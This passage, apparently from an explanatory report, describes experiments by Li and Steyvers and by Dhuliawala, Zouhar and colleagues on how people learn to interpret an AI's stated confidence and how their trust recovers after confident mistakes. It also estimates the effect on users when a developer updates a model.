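People who worked with the overconfident or underconfident AI eventually judged it as accurately as people who worked with the standard one. The reversed AI, whose high confidence meant a likely error, was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants were still no more than 60% accurate over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

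Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which the user converts the AI's stated confidence *c* into her own estimate *v* that the AI is right:

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The intercept *b* is her general trust in the AI, and the slope *w* is how strongly she responds to differences in its confidence. This has the same form as Platt scaling, so the model describes users as doing in their heads what a developer does with software. After each trial, the user compares her estimate with the outcome *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The error *δ* = *g* − *v* then changes both values:

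$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha_b\,\delta, \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha_w\,\delta\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates *α* determine how far one error moves each value, and they can differ between right and wrong answers.

Suppose a user starts with an intercept of 0.6 and a slope of 0.7, close to the averages the researchers inferred. She reads a stated 50% as 65% and a stated 90% as about 90%. The AI then states 90% and is wrong. With the overconfident group's learning rates for wrong answers (0.46 for the intercept and 0.05 for the slope), her intercept falls to 0.19 and her slope to 0.60. This lowers her estimates across the scale, mainly through the intercept, so she now reads 50% as 55% and 90% as 82%.

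By the end, the average intercept in the overconfident group had fallen to −1.9, and the slope had risen to about 2.8. These values mean that participants considered the AI more likely right than wrong only when it stated confidence above about 66%, up from roughly 25% at the start. The best cut-off was 75%, so they had learned most, but not all, of the correction.

In the reversed group, people who learned ended with an average slope of −2.15, so they took high confidence as a sign of error. Those who didn't learn ended at 0.01, so they practically ignored the AI's confidence. The model's estimated learning rates for the slope were much lower for those who didn't learn, but because the researchers had sorted people by how well they did, these rates describe the difference between the groups without showing what caused it.

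The task was also very favourable to learning. An ideal observer who knew the AI's pattern could have correctly judged whether an answer was right 97% of the time, because the AI's confidence in its right answers hardly overlapped with its confidence in its wrong ones. The distributions imply an AUROC above 0.99, whereas many of the language models in earlier sections scored between 0.7 and 0.8. With an AUROC of 0.75 and similarly shaped distributions, even an ideal observer would judge correctly only about 68% of the time. The user would also learn much less from each piece of feedback.

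The standard AI was also miscalibrated. It was almost always right when it stated 70% confidence, so people in that group also had something to learn. Li and Steyvers list other limits, including the single session and immediate feedback. Participants also had no useful judgment of their own to compare with the AI's. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn to judge an AI's answers, but not that they get better at choosing between those answers and their own.

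### Confident mistakes and recovery

An AI's errors may also come in a short burst after a period of good performance. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgment, and then learned the outcome.

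In the control group, the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether its answers were right throughout, ranging from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. A second group saw ten such answers, then five wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more like the first ten. Afterwards, these participants bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89%.

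A third group saw five right answers given with low confidence instead of the confident mistakes. These answers reduced bets less than the mistakes did. After the fifteenth question, participants earned 5.2 cents per question in the control group, 4.2 cents in the group that saw the unconfident right answers, and 4.0 cents in the group that saw the confident mistakes.

The researchers then varied the number of confident mistakes. This table compares the questions up to the fortieth, starting after the mistakes, with the last 20:

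| Confident mistakes | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, last 20 | Correct judgments, up to question 40 | Correct judgments, last 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After the AI made five or more mistakes, people's judgments partly recovered, but their bets hardly did. Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust in the AI. But participants bet on their own judgment of whether the AI was right, so they could also bet that it was wrong. A small bet may therefore mean that they were no longer sure how to interpret the AI's confidence. Betting small cost them money, because anyone who is usually right earns the most on average by making the largest bet. The same is true of Ma and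 colleagues' betting method.

When the AI made confident mistakes only on maths questions or only on trivia, bets fell on both types, by an estimated 0.94 cents for the type with the mistakes and 0.53 cents for the other. A user may therefore discount a calibrated answer in one subject because of mistakes in another.

### Why some users adapt and others stay cautious

In Li and Steyvers' experiment, the AI's confidence followed one pattern throughout, so every trial helped participants learn it. In the betting game, a few answers contradicted a pattern participants had already learned, and then the old pattern returned. Participants couldn't know whether more such mistakes would follow, so some caution was reasonable, at least at first.

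The experiments also measured different things. Li and Steyvers recorded only whether people judged the AI's answers correctly, and by that measure participants in the betting game also recovered, at least partly. The lasting effect was mainly on how much they were willing to bet. If people corrected an intercept and a slope after every answer, we would expect 45 normal answers to undo most of the damage. But that model has no separate value for how likely the AI is to change again, and the possibility of another change may have kept the bets low.

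Feedback is the other important difference. Participants in both experiments learned the truth after every answer. When Li and colleagues withheld it, people could not check their own confidence or the AI's against outcomes, and their confidence drifted towards the AI's. A small error can also be hard to notice, as in the earlier photo experiment.

### When the model changes

A model update can change what the AI's stated confidence means after users have learned to interpret it. Li and Steyvers didn't change the AI partway through their experiment, but we can use their formula to estimate the effect. Suppose a user has adapted to the overconfident AI, with an intercept of −1.9 and a slope of 2.8, and the developer then replaces that AI with a perfectly calibrated model. Until she relearns the scale, she will still read a stated 60% as about 32% and a stated 80% as about 88%. She will reject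 answers at 60% that are more likely right than wrong, so the better calibrated model can lead to worse decisions.

An update in the other direction would resemble the betting game. Users who had learned to trust the stated numbers would see the system make a series of confident mistakes, and they might stay cautious even after the developer fixed the problem.

A developer can avoid much of this by recalibrating each new model before release, so that a displayed 70% means what it did before, even if the model's raw confidence has changed a lot. This works only if the old numbers were accurate. Users who have learned to discount a system's confidence have to adjust when the developer first corrects it. Telling them about the change may help, but a warning about miscalibration did not improve decisions in the photo experiment. Feedback on new cases is probably more effective, though it can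 be slow. Li and Steyvers' participants saw 50 outcomes in about nine minutes, while a lender may wait years to learn whether a single loan was repaid.
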